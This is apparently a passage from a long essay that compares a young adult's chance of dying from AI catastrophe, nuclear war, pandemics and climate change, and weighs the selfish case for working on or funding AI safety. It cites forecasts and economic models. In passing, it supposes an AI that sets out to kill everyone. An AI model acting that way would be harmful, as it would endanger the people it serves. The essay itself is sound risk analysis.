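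Shulman and Thornley's estimate also depends heavily on spreading the danger evenly over a century. Ord assumed a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrived. Many forecasters now expect it much sooner. If the 50% chance applied to the next ten years instead, all of Ord's AI risk for the century would fall within that decade, and an American's total risk would be about 6% rather than 1%. Shulman and Thornley's estimate is best seen as a cautious baseline that uses older forecasts.

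They also assume that everyone is equally likely to die. The United States is an obvious target for a nuclear attack, but it is also rich and grows a lot of food, so Americans' risk could be above or below the world average.

### Reading 1 in 6 as a chance of death

A much higher estimate of personal risk appears in the blurb of *What's the Worst That Could Happen?* (2021), by the Australian politician Andrew Leigh. It puts a typical American's chance of dying in a catastrophe such as a nuclear war, a bioterrorist attack or an AI disaster at 1 in 6, fifteen times the chance of dying in a car crash and thirty-one times the chance of being murdered.

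The 1 in 6 is Ord's estimate of total existential risk over the next hundred years. For three reasons, it isn't the chance that any given person will be killed.

Most adults will not live another hundred years. If the risk is constant over time, a 40-year-old who expects to live 40 more years has about a 7% chance of seeing an existential catastrophe. People can also survive existential catastrophes. If half of such catastrophes would kill this person, their chance of dying in one is about 3.5%.

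The remaining error is that 1 in 6 leaves out catastrophes that would kill billions of people without permanently ruining humanity's prospects, including nearly all nuclear wars. This makes the figure too low. If we use Ord's 5% for a full-scale nuclear war and again assume that five people in nine would die, the 40-year-old's risk rises by about 1.1 percentage points, to a total of about 4.6%, or 1 in 22.

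The comparison with cars changes less than the risk of catastrophe itself, because a shorter period also reduces the risk from cars. At Shulman and Thornley's rate, the same person has about a 0.4% chance of dying in a car accident over those 40 years. That makes catastrophes about 11 times as dangerous as cars, fairly close to Leigh's figure of 15.

### Deaths from heat and cold

Climate change plays little or no part in most of these estimates, although it is already killing people. Spratt's *Could Four Billion People Die at 3°C?* (2026) cites an estimate by the Lancet Countdown, an annual review of climate and health, that heat killed an average of 546,000 people a year between 2012 and 2021. Heat deaths had risen by 63% since the 1990s. Warming did not cause all of them, since heat also killed people before the climate changed. The Lancet Countdown's *2026 Report* (2026) calls on governments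 to recognise climate change as a global health emergency.

Climate change will contribute to about 250,000 deaths a year over the coming decades, according to climatetippingpoints.info's *Fact-Check* (2026). The danger is very uneven, but spread evenly over everyone alive, it would be about 30 micromorts a year, roughly the risk of running four marathons.

The best guide to who faces this risk comes from the Climate Impact Lab, a group of economists and climate scientists. Grover-Kopec, Carleton and Greenstone (2026), in *Human Health*, projected how temperature changes will affect death rates by 2050 if the world is heading for 3°C of warming by the end of the century. They added the extra deaths from heat, subtracted the deaths from cold that warming prevents, and allowed for people getting richer and adapting. The last column below gives the risk over 30 years if the 2050 rate applied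 in every year.

| Place | Change in deaths per 100,000 people a year | Over 30 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Niger | +68 | +2.0% |
| Pakistan | +51 | +1.5% |
| Kuwait | +25 | +0.8% |
| Madrid | +16 | +0.5% |
| Phoenix, Arizona | +12 | +0.4% |
| Northern US and Rocky Mountains | −30 to −60 | −0.9% to −1.8% |
| Scandinavia | below −70 | below −2.1% |

The increase in Niger is larger than Africa's present malaria death rate of 52 per 100,000. In Scandinavia, climate change saves lives overall because milder winters prevent more deaths than hotter summers cause. The worst-hit countries have less than a 10% chance of avoiding an increase, and a 10–25% chance of an increase twice as large as projected.

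These figures cover temperature alone. They leave out floods, failed harvests and wars, which could matter more in a poor country than heat itself.

### Two young adults

The numbers in that table are averages over all ages, so they don't directly apply to a 23-year-old. *Valuing the Global Mortality Consequences of Climate Change* (Carleton et al., 2022) used data from 40 countries and found that extreme heat and cold are especially dangerous for the elderly. A young adult's risk should therefore be well below the average.

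But *Heat disproportionately kills young people*, a study of Mexico, found that heat mostly kills people under 35, while cold mostly kills people over 35, especially those over 70. It projects that as the climate warms, the extra deaths will be concentrated among small children and people aged 18 to 34. The projections assume that Mexico does nothing more to adapt, so the numbers may be too high. Still, a young person would suffer more than their share of the harm from hotter summers and get little of the benefit from milder winters.

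The large negative numbers in the table therefore mostly don't apply to a young adult in Stockholm or Chicago, since few people that age die of cold. The extra danger from heat is also small, because rich people have air conditioning and good hospitals. This person's 30-year risk from climate change is probably close to zero and below 0.1%.

For someone of the same age in Niger, the starting estimate is 2%, which is a little too high because the death rate will take time to reach its 2050 level. If the increase began around 2005 and grows linearly, the 30-year risk is about 1.6%. If young adults face only a fifth of the average risk, theirs is 0.3%, but if Niger resembles Mexico, it could be 1.6% or more. About 1% is a reasonable middle estimate, at least ten times the risk in Stockholm or Chicago.

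Longer forecasts look much worse, but mostly for people who are not yet adults or not yet born. According to the Climate Impact Lab's summary of the 40-country study, climate change in a high-emissions scenario would by 2099 raise deaths by 106.7 per 100,000 in low-income countries and lower them by 25.2 per 100,000 in high-income ones. The economist Daniel Bressler projected 83 million extra deaths by 2100, with 4.6 million a year by the end of the century, according to a summary by the investment firm Mirova. A steady rise to that yearly level from 2020 would total about 184 million deaths, so most of Bressler's 83 million must come late in the century, and someone who is 23 now would be 97 in 2100.

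### The claim that billions will die

Some campaigners use far higher numbers, often saying that actuaries have predicted two billion deaths at 2°C of warming and four billion at 3°C. If four billion people were going to die by 2050, the average person would have nearly a one in two chance of being among them, and climate change would be a far greater personal danger than AI in all but the most extreme AI forecasts.

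The numbers come from a table in *Planetary Solvency* (Trust, Saye and colleagues, 2025), a report by the University of Exeter and the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA), a British professional body. The report sets out a scale for rating disasters, with "extreme" as the worst grade. Warming of 3°C or more by 2050 and more than four billion deaths both appear in the "extreme" row, and many readers assumed that the warming would cause the deaths.

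The IFoA's *Planetary Solvency* does not forecast deaths. Trust and colleagues left mortality out of their assessment because there was so little research to base it on. In a clarification on the report's web page, the IFoA compares the report's scale to hospital triage, where a very high temperature and a failing organ might both count as critical even if neither causes the other.

People who are very worried about climate change have also criticised the claim. Spratt, who expects the world to reach 2°C of warming around 2040, worked out that two billion deaths by then would mean about 130 million a year, and called this "simply not credible". He suspects that the table reuses its figures for lost income as its death figures, so that losing half the world's income means losing half its people. But income can fall sharply without death rates rising, as happened in the US between 1929 and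 1933, when output fell by 30%.

The "1,000-ton rule" is a more serious basis for a high estimate. Joshua Pearce and Richard Parncutt reviewed the literature and concluded that burning about 1,000 tons of fossil carbon causes one early death in the future. At 2°C of warming, this implies roughly a billion deaths (with a range from 300 million to three billion) over the next century, most of them among poor people.

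Grover-Kopec and colleagues expect about ten times as many extra deaths from temperature in the poorer half of the world as in the richer half. If Pearce and Parncutt's billion deaths in a century followed the same pattern and came at a steady ten million a year, the 30-year risk would be about 6% for an average person in the poorer half and 0.6% in the richer half. These are sensible upper estimates, but they are probably too high for the next 30 years because the worst effects come later, and Pearce and Parncutt's rule is only a rough guide.

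The lack of analysis behind the four billion figure doesn't mean the risk of a climate disaster is zero. Trust and colleagues argue that standard assessments leave out the most severe possibilities, such as a collapse of the Atlantic currents that could destroy more than half the land suitable for growing wheat and maize. A follow-up report announced by the University of Exeter (2026) suggests that temperatures may also rise faster than many models assume. Even a 1% chance that half of humanity would die within 30 years would add 0.5 percentage points to the average person's risk of dying in that period. For someone in Stockholm, that would be much larger than the risk from ordinary heatwaves.

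### What protects a person from each threat

The ordinary effects of heat are the best-measured part of the danger from climate change. Researchers can compare death rates on hot and mild days in 40 countries, and nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. But these effects are also the part of the danger that matters least to a rich young person. Projections for 2050 also depend on guesses about emissions, growth and adaptation, and the risk of a climate-driven collapse is nearly as speculative as the risk from AI.

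Climate change is also gradual. Sea level could take a thousand years to finish rising in response to 3°C of warming, and models suggest that a collapse of the Atlantic currents would take about a century. Someone in Phoenix can wait to see how hot it gets and move north in 2045 if necessary. Waiting is a much worse plan for nuclear war or AI, because a nuclear war could begin and end in an afternoon and there might be no useful warning of a dangerous AI.

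Wealth protects people well from heat. Djibouti and Kuwait have similar climates, but Djibouti can expect 55 extra deaths per 100,000 people, while Kuwait, which is much richer, can expect 25. Grover-Kopec and colleagues calculate that there would be seven times as many temperature-related deaths in 2050 if incomes did not grow.

Location matters just as much, even within one country. Deaths are projected to rise by 30 per 100,000 people in the hot south-east of Bolivia, but to fall by 17 per 100,000 in La Paz, high in the Andes. Someone in the south-east could therefore avoid this danger by moving a few hundred miles.

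People can partly protect themselves from pandemics and nuclear wars. A person with savings, good masks and a job they can do alone has a better chance of avoiding infection. Living far from cities and military bases helps against bombs, though less against a global famine. Wealth and distance probably wouldn't protect anyone for long from an AI that set out to kill everyone. They might help in a milder AI catastrophe, but it is hard to know in advance which people or places would be safe.

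### When climate change is the greater worry

The selfish case for worrying more about climate change than AI is strongest for people in poor, hot countries. On the low estimate for AI, someone in Niger has a 0.3% chance of being killed by AI in the next 30 years, compared with a roughly 1% chance of being killed by climate change. The low estimate is not unusual, and many sceptics would give a lower one.

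Counting only deaths also understates how much climate change could harm a selfish person, who cares about living well too. Spratt cites Australian researchers who estimate that 3°C of warming would do 40% damage to the world economy by the end of the century. Trust and colleagues warn of a 50% loss between 2070 and 2090, when today's 23-year-old would be between 67 and 87. Growing old in a shrinking economy would be a loss even for someone who is never close to dying of heat. But an AI catastrophe could also ruin survivors' lives, so this argument strengthens the case for focusing on climate change only if an AI catastrophe is much less likely than this economic damage.

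Even if climate change is the smaller danger, a selfish person should put their effort where it most reduces their own risk, and they can do a lot about heat. In Faisalabad, Pakistan, the projected increase is 81 deaths per 100,000 people a year, or 810 micromorts. Someone there who earns a tenth of the average American income might value avoiding a micromort at $1 instead of $10. An air conditioner that halved the added risk would be worth about $400 a year to them, so it would be in their interest if it cost less than that to buy and run. The main obstacle may be electricity, since Climate Impact Lab's *Energy* shows that many of the worst-hit regions lack the power they would need for cooling.

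This gives people a selfish reason to protect themselves from the heat, but not to prevent climate change. Mirova reports Bressler's estimate that the lifetime emissions of an average American cause 0.29 extra deaths by 2100. An American who avoided all of those emissions would lower their own risk of death by only about 0.00003 micromorts, because the benefit would be spread across billions of people.

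For a young person in a rich, temperate country, the case for putting climate change first is much weaker. Even the low estimate of their risk from AI is several times their likely risk from heat. Climate change would come first only if they thought an AI catastrophe was very unlikely and a sudden climate disaster was fairly likely.

### The threats on one scale

The table gives the chance that someone aged about 23 will die from each threat in the next 30 years. The AI figures are those worked out earlier. For nuclear war, the low estimate uses Shulman and Thornley's 3% a century, the middle one uses the Metaculus forecast, and the high one is the commenter's. The pandemic figures cover only engineered pandemics.

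The rows shouldn't be added together, because the threats overlap. For example, if terrorists used AI to design a virus, the deaths could count under both AI and pandemics. The figures for cars and ordinary causes are there for comparison. A young adult in Niger faces many dangers that a British life table does not reflect.

| Threat | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 0.3% | 4.5% | 35% |
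| Nuclear war, for a Briton | 0.5% | 2% | 5.7% |
| Engineered pandemic | 0.3% | 1% | 1.6% |
| Climate change, in a poor hot country | 0.3% | 1% | 6% |
| Climate change, in a rich temperate country | about 0% | below 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Car accident, for an American | – | 0.3% | – |
| All ordinary causes, for a British man | – | 5.3% | – |

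## How much one person's work lowers their own risk

On the middle estimate, AI has a 4.5% chance of killing a 23-year-old within 30 years. That is 45,000 micromorts, so at $10 per micromort, removing the whole risk would be worth about $450,000 to him. One person can remove only a small part of the risk, and the selfish case for working on AI safety depends on the size of that part.

In 2023, someone posted three simple models on the Effective Altruism Forum that estimate how much one person's work on AI safety lowers the risk of existential catastrophe. The estimates are in microdooms, which are one-in-a-million chances of existential catastrophe, and assume that about 350 people were working on AI safety at the time. The poster called the models extremely naive, but few people have tried to estimate the figure.

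### Three models of one career

The logarithmic model assumes diminishing returns, so each new worker adds less than the one before. It supposes that 100,000 workers would lower the chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, compared with having none. This formula reproduces the post's result:

R(n) = 20% × ln(1 + n) / ln(1 + 100,000)

R(n) is the amount by which n workers lower the risk, and ln is the natural logarithm. Adding one person to a field of 350 lowers the risk by a further:

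20% × ln(352/351) / ln(100,001) = 20% × 0.002845 / 11.513 ≈ 0.0049%

This is about 49 microdooms. The choice of 100,000 matters little. If it took 10 million people to achieve the same 20 points, one more worker would still avert 35 microdooms. The number of people already in the field matters far more. By this formula, the first person to work on AI safety averted about 12,000 microdooms, over 240 times as many as the 351st.

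In the Pareto model, a tenth of the workers have nine-tenths of the impact. If 350 people together lower the risk by 10 percentage points, they avert 100,000 microdooms, or 286 each on average. But the median worker averts only 31. Even someone at the 90th percentile averts 269, which is below the average because a few people at the top avert far more.

In the linear model, the risk falls by 10 percentage points as the field grows from 350 people to 10,000. Every newcomer contributes equally, so each lowers the risk by about 10 microdooms.

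In the logarithmic model, the first 350 workers together lower the risk by 10.2 percentage points, an average of 291 microdooms each, which is close to the other estimate of 286. The next person averts only 49 because the earlier workers made the easiest gains. The figure for the next person is the relevant one for anyone deciding whether to join. If returns diminish at the same rate in the Pareto model, a newcomer of median ability averts about 5 microdooms instead of 31.

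### A larger field

The field has grown since then. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 1,100 people worked on AI safety full time, 600 of them on technical research and 500 on other work such as policy and advocacy. The technical side was growing by about 21% a year. If the whole field grew at that rate, it would have reached about 1,400 people by late 2026.

| Model | Microdooms per person, 350 workers | Microdooms per person, 1,400 workers |
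|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, next worker | 49 | 12 |
| Pareto, median worker | 31 | 8 |
| Pareto, average worker | 286 | 71 |
| Linear, next worker | 10 | 10 |

The Pareto figures in the last column assume that the whole field still lowers the risk by 10 points. If the field now lowers it by more, the figures are too low.

The figure of 1,400 is uncertain because it starts from a count that covers only organisations known for AI safety and relies on guesses about how many of their staff work on it. A researcher at one university group said it had about 18 people doing technical safety work, although the list gave it ten. Someone at another centre thought that only about a quarter of its 25 listed staff should count.

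Other headcount estimates differ by more. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* says that a few thousand people are focused on the most important challenges from AI. If there are 3,000, the logarithmic model gives 6 microdooms for the next person. At the other extreme, Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people trying to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. If the plane has 350 seats, the model again gives 49 microdooms.

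### Reasons to expect less

The logarithmic model only makes sense if the risk of an AI catastrophe is above 20%, since a smaller risk can't fall by 20 percentage points. The middle estimate of the risk over the next 30 years was 9%. If 100,000 workers could eliminate that risk, one more worker today would avert about 5.6 microdooms. The worker would survive half of those catastrophes, so their own risk of death would fall by only 2.8 micromorts.

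Someone else might have done the work anyway. If the runner-up for a job would have been just as good, the person who gets it makes no difference by taking it. In *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, Hazem (2026) assumed that 30% of a new researcher's work would not have happened otherwise, and admitted that this was a judgment call.

How much one person's work lowers their own risk probably depends on the job. Many training programmes in AI safety accept fewer than 3% of applicants, so there is no shortage of keen beginners. Experienced researchers who can supervise them are much harder to find, as are good managers and people who can decide which projects to fund.

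Hazem, a first-year university student choosing a career, also expected to have little time. Someone who graduates in 2029 might work for only 3.6 years before AGI arrives. Beginners produce less than experienced researchers, so Hazem counted this as 1.7 years of average work, out of about 15,000 for the whole field. The rest of the calculation goes roughly like this:

1. Adding 1.7 years to 15,000 is about 0.00016 of a doubling.
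2. If each doubling of effort cuts the remaining risk by 5%, the career removes about 8 millionths of the risk.
3. If only 30% of the work is additional, that falls to 2.5 millionths.
4. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.75%, the career averts about 0.02 microdooms, which are worth 20 cents to the worker.

But the 0.75% was a mistake. Hazem had attributed it to Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters, and one of its members pointed out that the group's 2022 estimate was 25%. Hazem then warned readers that other numbers in the post were probably wrong too. At a 25% risk, the career averts about 0.6 microdooms, worth $6 to the worker.

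Safety work can even increase the danger. In the comments on Hazem's post, Yudkowsky argued that the hard part is doing any good at all, because useless research distracts people and exaggerated results give them false hope. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, thought that much of the safety research done so far had sped up AI development by making AI easier to sell.

Hazem wondered whether to model the field's effect as a 90% chance of lowering the risk and a 10% chance of raising it by the same amount. That would reduce the expected benefit by a fifth, while 60 to 40 odds would reduce it by four-fifths. If harm were more likely than good, a selfish person would have a reason to stay out of the field.

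Some people distrust this way of estimating the value of a career. A commenter on the 2023 models quoted Holden Karnofsky, who argued in 2011, when he worked at the charity evaluator GiveWell, that estimates built on guesses need a large adjustment towards what one would have expected beforehand. In his experience, the more closely GiveWell examined an estimate of a charity's impact, the more unwarranted optimism it found. GiveWell mostly studies global health charities, which have measurable results. Nobody can check how many microdooms a researcher has averted, so the adjustment should be larger here.

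Suppose someone would have guessed that a typical career averts one microdoom, and trusts that guess as much as the model's estimate of 49. A reasonable compromise is 7, which differs from each figure by a factor of seven.

For most people, then, 49 is a generous estimate.

### What the worker gets back

At $10 per micromort, 49 microdooms are worth $490 to the worker, assuming any catastrophe would kill them. In a field of 1,400 people, the logarithmic model's 12 microdooms are worth $120.

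The worker would have to lower their own risk of death by one percentage point, or 10,000 micromorts, to justify giving up $100,000. This is about 200 times the 49 microdooms in the original model and 800 times the updated figure.

A career in AI safety could easily cost someone that much. If they could earn $20,000 a year more elsewhere, they would lose $100,000 in five years and $600,000 in thirty. The $600,000 is more than the $450,000 that removing the whole danger would be worth to the 23-year-old, so he should refuse the thirty-year career even if he could make AI completely safe on his own.

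The work also takes far more time than it adds to the person's own expected life. For someone with fifty years left to live, avoiding 49 micromorts of risk adds about 21 hours of expected life, while a full career takes around 80,000 hours.

### If survivors could live for 1,400 years

If AGI goes well, it might also cure ageing, and then the worker would have much more to lose by dying. Suppose survivors could expect to live another 1,400 years instead of 40. If the value of the worker's life rose in proportion, it would be 35 times as high, or $350 million, and avoiding each micromort would be worth $350.

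The 49 microdooms would then be worth about $17,000 to the worker, or about $4,300 using the updated figure of 12. A $100,000 sacrifice is 6 times the first amount and 23 times the second.

Justifying the $100,000 would take a reduction of 286 micromorts, which is also the average in the 2023 Pareto model. Someone near the top of a field of 350 people might therefore have passed the test if their work was additional and they expected to live for 1,400 years, but a typical newcomer today would not.

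Multiplying by 35 is also generous. The prospect of a very long life doesn't give people 35 times as much money to spend on safety, and they would get that life only if AGI went well and ageing proved curable. That prospect would also make every other way of staying alive until then more valuable.

### Better ways to stay alive

The 2023 simulation of someone born in 2001 came with a list of ways to improve that person's chances. Its author guessed that living healthily and avoiding dangerous activities could raise their chance of surviving until AGI by about one percentage point, and that working on AI safety would probably avert at least a few microdooms (each a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe). The author thought both were much better choices than speeding up AGI, even for most purely selfish people.

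But one percentage point is 10,000 micromorts. By the author's figures, healthy living lowers a selfish person's risk of death thousands of times as much as averting a few microdooms would, and about 200 times as much as averting the 49 microdooms in the logarithmic model.

The one percentage point is only a guess, but it is plausible for someone with bad habits. At 0.21 micromorts per cigarette, a person who smokes ten a day would avoid about 770 micromorts a year by quitting. That adds up to one percentage point (10,000 micromorts) in 13 years, not counting the slow damage from smoking. Someone who already exercises, doesn't smoke and drives carefully has less to gain, but lowering their risk by a hundredth of a percentage point (100 micromorts) would still be about twice the reduction of 49 micromorts.

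The list also includes brain preservation, which the author called a weird edge case, in the hope that future technology could revive someone who died before AGI. The simulated person has a 10% chance of dying before AGI, so preservation would help them more than a 49-micromort reduction in risk if its chance of working were above about 1 in 2,000. That is a low threshold, but some people think the chance is even lower, and preservation costs money.

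A selfish person might also try to change when AGI arrives. A delay gives people more time to make AGI safe, but some will die of other causes while they wait. Acceleration has the opposite effects. One person can hardly move the date, whichever direction would be better for them. Even if a year's delay lowered their risk by a full percentage point, they would have to delay AGI for the whole world by nearly two days to match a reduction of 49 micromorts.

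| Action | Fall in own risk, in micromorts | Value at $10 each |
|---|---|---|
| Living healthily | 10,000 | $100,000 |
| Brain preservation, if it has a 1% chance of working | 1,000 | $10,000 |
| Joining a safety field of 350 people | 49 | $490 |
| Delaying AGI by a day, if a year's delay is worth one percentage point | 27 | $270 |
| Joining a safety field of 1,400 people | 12 | $120 |

These values leave out the money and effort each action takes. But the gap between the first row and the last is so wide that a selfish person who is afraid of AI should almost certainly start with their own health.

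### Letting other people do it

Safety work does so little for the worker because nearly all of the benefit goes to other people. If a career lowers the probability of catastrophe by 49 in a million (49 microdooms), and any catastrophe would kill everyone, it saves on average about 390,000 of the eight billion people now alive. The worker gets one eight-billionth of that benefit but makes all the sacrifices the career requires.

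Even on very sceptical assumptions, Hazem found that a safety career does as much good as giving GiveWell's charities about $5 million a year. The estimate is that high because it includes the benefit to about 90 billion present and future people. On the same assumptions, the worker's own share was worth about 20 cents.

Like the residents below the dam, a selfish person therefore does best by free riding. In the logarithmic model, 1,400 workers lower the risk by 12.6 percentage points, or 126,000 microdooms. If one of them leaves for a better-paid job, that reduction shrinks by about 12 microdooms. The person who left keeps 99.99% of the protection and earns a higher salary.

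If the other 1,399 did the same, all 12.6 points would disappear, so a government might tax everyone to pay for the work.

The 2022 post had already conceded that selfishness probably didn't justify the work. It estimated the risk at 3.7%, which meant its author would have had to remove more than a quarter of the danger by himself to justify giving up $100,000.

### Jobs that cost nothing

The comparison so far assumes that the worker gives something up, but some safety jobs are interesting and pay well. A job that someone would happily do anyway is worth taking for selfish reasons, however few microdooms it averts. Their own safety hardly affects the choice, though, because $490 spread over a 40-year career is about $12 a year. If a selfish person had two equally enjoyable offers, the reduction in their own risk could lead them to choose the safety job if the other paid $10 a year more,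 but not if it paid $20 more. With the updated figure of $120, the limit is $3 a year.

Someone could spend months trying to enter the field and fail, because each training place has so many applicants. People good enough to succeed often give up other well-paid options, including jobs making AI more powerful.

### People with unusual influence

A few people lower the risk by much more than the average worker does. If the best 35 of 350 workers achieved nine-tenths of a 10-percentage-point reduction, each of them averted about 2,600 microdooms. That was worth about $26,000 to each of them, only a quarter of $100,000. In a field of 1,400 with the same total effect, the work of each person in the best tenth would be worth about $6,400 to that person.

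The head of an AI company might lower their own risk far more by cancelling a single dangerous project. Such people are usually rich and would pay more than $10 to avoid a micromort. If the American ratio of 156 times yearly income also holds for individuals, which is a rough assumption, removing a 1% risk of death is worth about a year and a half of income, whatever a person earns.

AI Impacts gives an example of someone who would take that risk. A developer must decide whether to deploy the largest AI model so far or try to call off the project, and thinks there is a 1% chance that this model will be the one that threatens humanity. The developer cares a lot about humanity's future, but values it less than ten times as much as their own career. To them, a 1% chance of losing that future is therefore less bad than losing a tenth of their career. If calling off the project would harm their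 career more than that, they will deploy the model.

A purely selfish developer would make the same decision if cancelling cost more than a year and a half of income. Cancelling could easily cost more than that for a founder whose company's value depends on its next model.

Competition makes cancelling even less attractive. If there is a 90% chance that a rival would soon deploy an equally dangerous model anyway, cancelling lowers the developer's risk by only 0.1 percentage points, which is worth about two months' income.

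Customers face a smaller version of this choice. In another example from AI Impacts, someone can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000. They believe that using such systems gradually takes power from humanity, but one purchase adds very little to the problem. At $10 per micromort, a selfish customer should hire the human only if choosing the AI would add at least 990 micromorts to their own risk.

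In 2022, AI Impacts also expected that, in many scenarios, the catastrophe would come decades after the decisions that caused it. On that timeline, a selfish executive of 60 could have ignored much of the danger. Forecasters now expect AGI so much sooner that this executive has a good chance of being alive when it arrives.

Heads of government have the best selfish case for acting. If a leader could negotiate an agreement that lowered everyone's risk of death by five percentage points, even a 75-year-old leader with 11 years left would gain more than six months of expected life. That is much more time than the few weeks spent on talks, provided the agreement works and would not have happened without them.

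### Why developers keep going

Making the danger worse can even be in someone's interest. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a hypothetical OpenAI researcher who thinks that superintelligence will probably kill everyone. OpenAI will probably build it with or without the researcher, and if OpenAI closed, Google would build it. The job pays six or seven figures and might bring some power and fame if humanity survives.

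If this researcher's work adds 49 microdooms to the world's risk, the extra danger to them is equivalent to losing $490. An extra $500 in pay over their career would make up for it.

But *Making Sense of the Death Race* treats money as only part of the explanation. Engineers have often harmed themselves through overconfidence. The rocket pioneer Max Valier, for example, died in 1930 when his experimental engine exploded. AI researchers have also grown used to risks that other engineers would find shocking. Bridge builders generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure over fifty years, while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10–25%.

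The piece also suggests that some developers may not believe their own warnings deeply enough to picture themselves and their friends dying. This is a guess, but if it is right, those developers aren't knowingly trading their safety for money.

If the head of an AI company could substantially lower the risk, self-interest alone wouldn't clearly favour carrying on. Suppose they believed there was a 10% chance of catastrophe, and a 50% chance that a catastrophe would kill them. Their own risk of dying would be 5%, and halving it would be worth nearly four years' income. Someone who already had more money than they could spend might gladly pay that.

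The belief that other companies would build the technology anyway changes the answer. Elon Musk, who had called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, said in 2025 that he had held back for years before realising that "it's happening whether I do it or not". He preferred to take part, and he thought AI would most likely be good for humanity. Even if it wasn't, he said, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen".

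## What self-interested people would pay together

Someone who would be foolish to give up $100,000 to make AI safer might still gain from a law that made everyone pay a share. The residents below the dam were in this position.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, argued in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) that it would usually be worth spending at least 1% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) to reduce this risk, even if people placed no value on future generations. His reasoning explains well why selfish people might agree to pay together. But his model undercounts the cost, and correcting this lowers his figures a lot.

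### The comparison with Covid

Jones starts with Covid, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response, as people stayed at home and businesses closed. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, so similar spending might be worthwhile. Jones claims only that people will make large sacrifices to avoid a risk of this size, not that 4% was the right amount.

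The comparison has an important weakness, because safety research protects the person who pays for it no more than it protects anyone else. In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's paper, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) points out that people who stayed at home lowered their own risk more than anyone else's. A purely selfish person therefore had good reason to avoid restaurants in 2020, whatever other people did. Governments that paid for vaccines could also give them to their own citizens first.

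Jones's other starting point is the value of a statistical life. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, which is more than annual US GDP per person ($85,000). Spread over 20 years, that $100,000 is $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP per person. But this is the most people should pay to remove the whole risk, and spending might remove only part of it.

### The model

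In the model, one average person stands for everyone. This person has an income y and divides it between consumption, c, and safety, x. The danger comes once, after about ten years, and either kills everyone or passes. The person chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the wellbeing that consumption brings, δ(x) is the chance of extinction after spending x, and V is the value of the life that follows if the person survives. The factor β slightly reduces that value because it lies in the future. The best choice satisfies what economists call the first-order condition:

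u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is what one more dollar of consumption is worth to the person, and the right side is what they would gain in safety by spending that dollar on x. If the right side is larger, they should spend more on safety.

Jones rearranges the condition to give the share of income, s, that people should spend:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

The first term, η, is the percentage by which the danger falls when everyone spends 1% more. The last, v, is the value of a person's remaining life divided by their yearly consumption, about 180 for an average American. Jones thinks η is at least 0.01. With η at 0.01 and a 1% danger, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, so people should spend a little under 1.8% of their income.

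For a fuller answer, he needs a formula for how the danger falls as spending rises:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

δ₀ is the danger if nobody spends anything, and φ is the share of it that money can remove. N people each spend x, and α measures how well the money works. In Jones's baseline, the danger is 1% and money can remove half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part, which would lower the danger from 1% to 0.75%.

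With these numbers, the condition becomes:

e^(6.93s) = 4.23 × (1 − s)²

The left side rises with s because the easiest gains come first. The right side falls because people who have already spent a lot on safety have less to live on. The two sides are equal when s is 15.8%, so Jones concludes people should spend that share of GDP every year for ten years. That would lower the risk to 0.67%.

He also changed one assumption at a time:

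| Assumption | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The danger is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The danger is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the danger | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable danger | 7.2% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| People also care about one future generation | 29.5% |

### When the answer is zero

Sometimes even the first dollar isn't worth spending. Jones gives an approximate rule for this, under which the best spending is zero if:

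ξ × T × W < 1

ξ is the fraction of the removable danger that a year's GDP would eliminate, and T is the number of years until the danger comes. W is what people would pay to remove all of the removable danger, measured in years of GDP. In ten years' time, an average American's remaining life will be worth about 120 years of consumption, so removing a danger of 0.5% is worth 0.6 years. The baseline ratio is therefore 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, and people should spend.

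If the risk were 0.1%, the ratio would be 0.3 and they should spend nothing. They should also spend nothing if money were a fifth as effective, since the ratio would then be 0.6.

Nobody knows the right values for these numbers, so Jones ran the model ten million times with values picked at random. The danger ranged from 0% to 2%, the share of it that spending could remove from none to all, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%.

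Jones has since published the work as a chapter in a book from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation. The chapter's summary keeps the main figures but allows "a decade or two" for the danger to arrive.

### Ten years of spending at one year's cost

Jones's 15.8% is inconsistent with the value he puts on a life. Someone who paid 15.8% of $85,000 every year for ten years would spend about $134,000 to reduce their risk of death from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000, a quarter of what they would spend.

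The mistake comes from T in the rule. Ten years of spending buys about ten times as much safety as one year, but it also costs ten times as much. The model measures the value of a life in years of consumption and spending in ten-year blocks, so in effect it counts only one year of the cost. Counting all ten years divides the ratio by ten, which lowers the baseline ratio to 0.3 and the best level of spending to zero.

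The same correction applies to the simulations, and roughly four in five runs would then give zero. Jones's simpler estimate falls from 1.8% to 0.18% a year, or about $55 billion.

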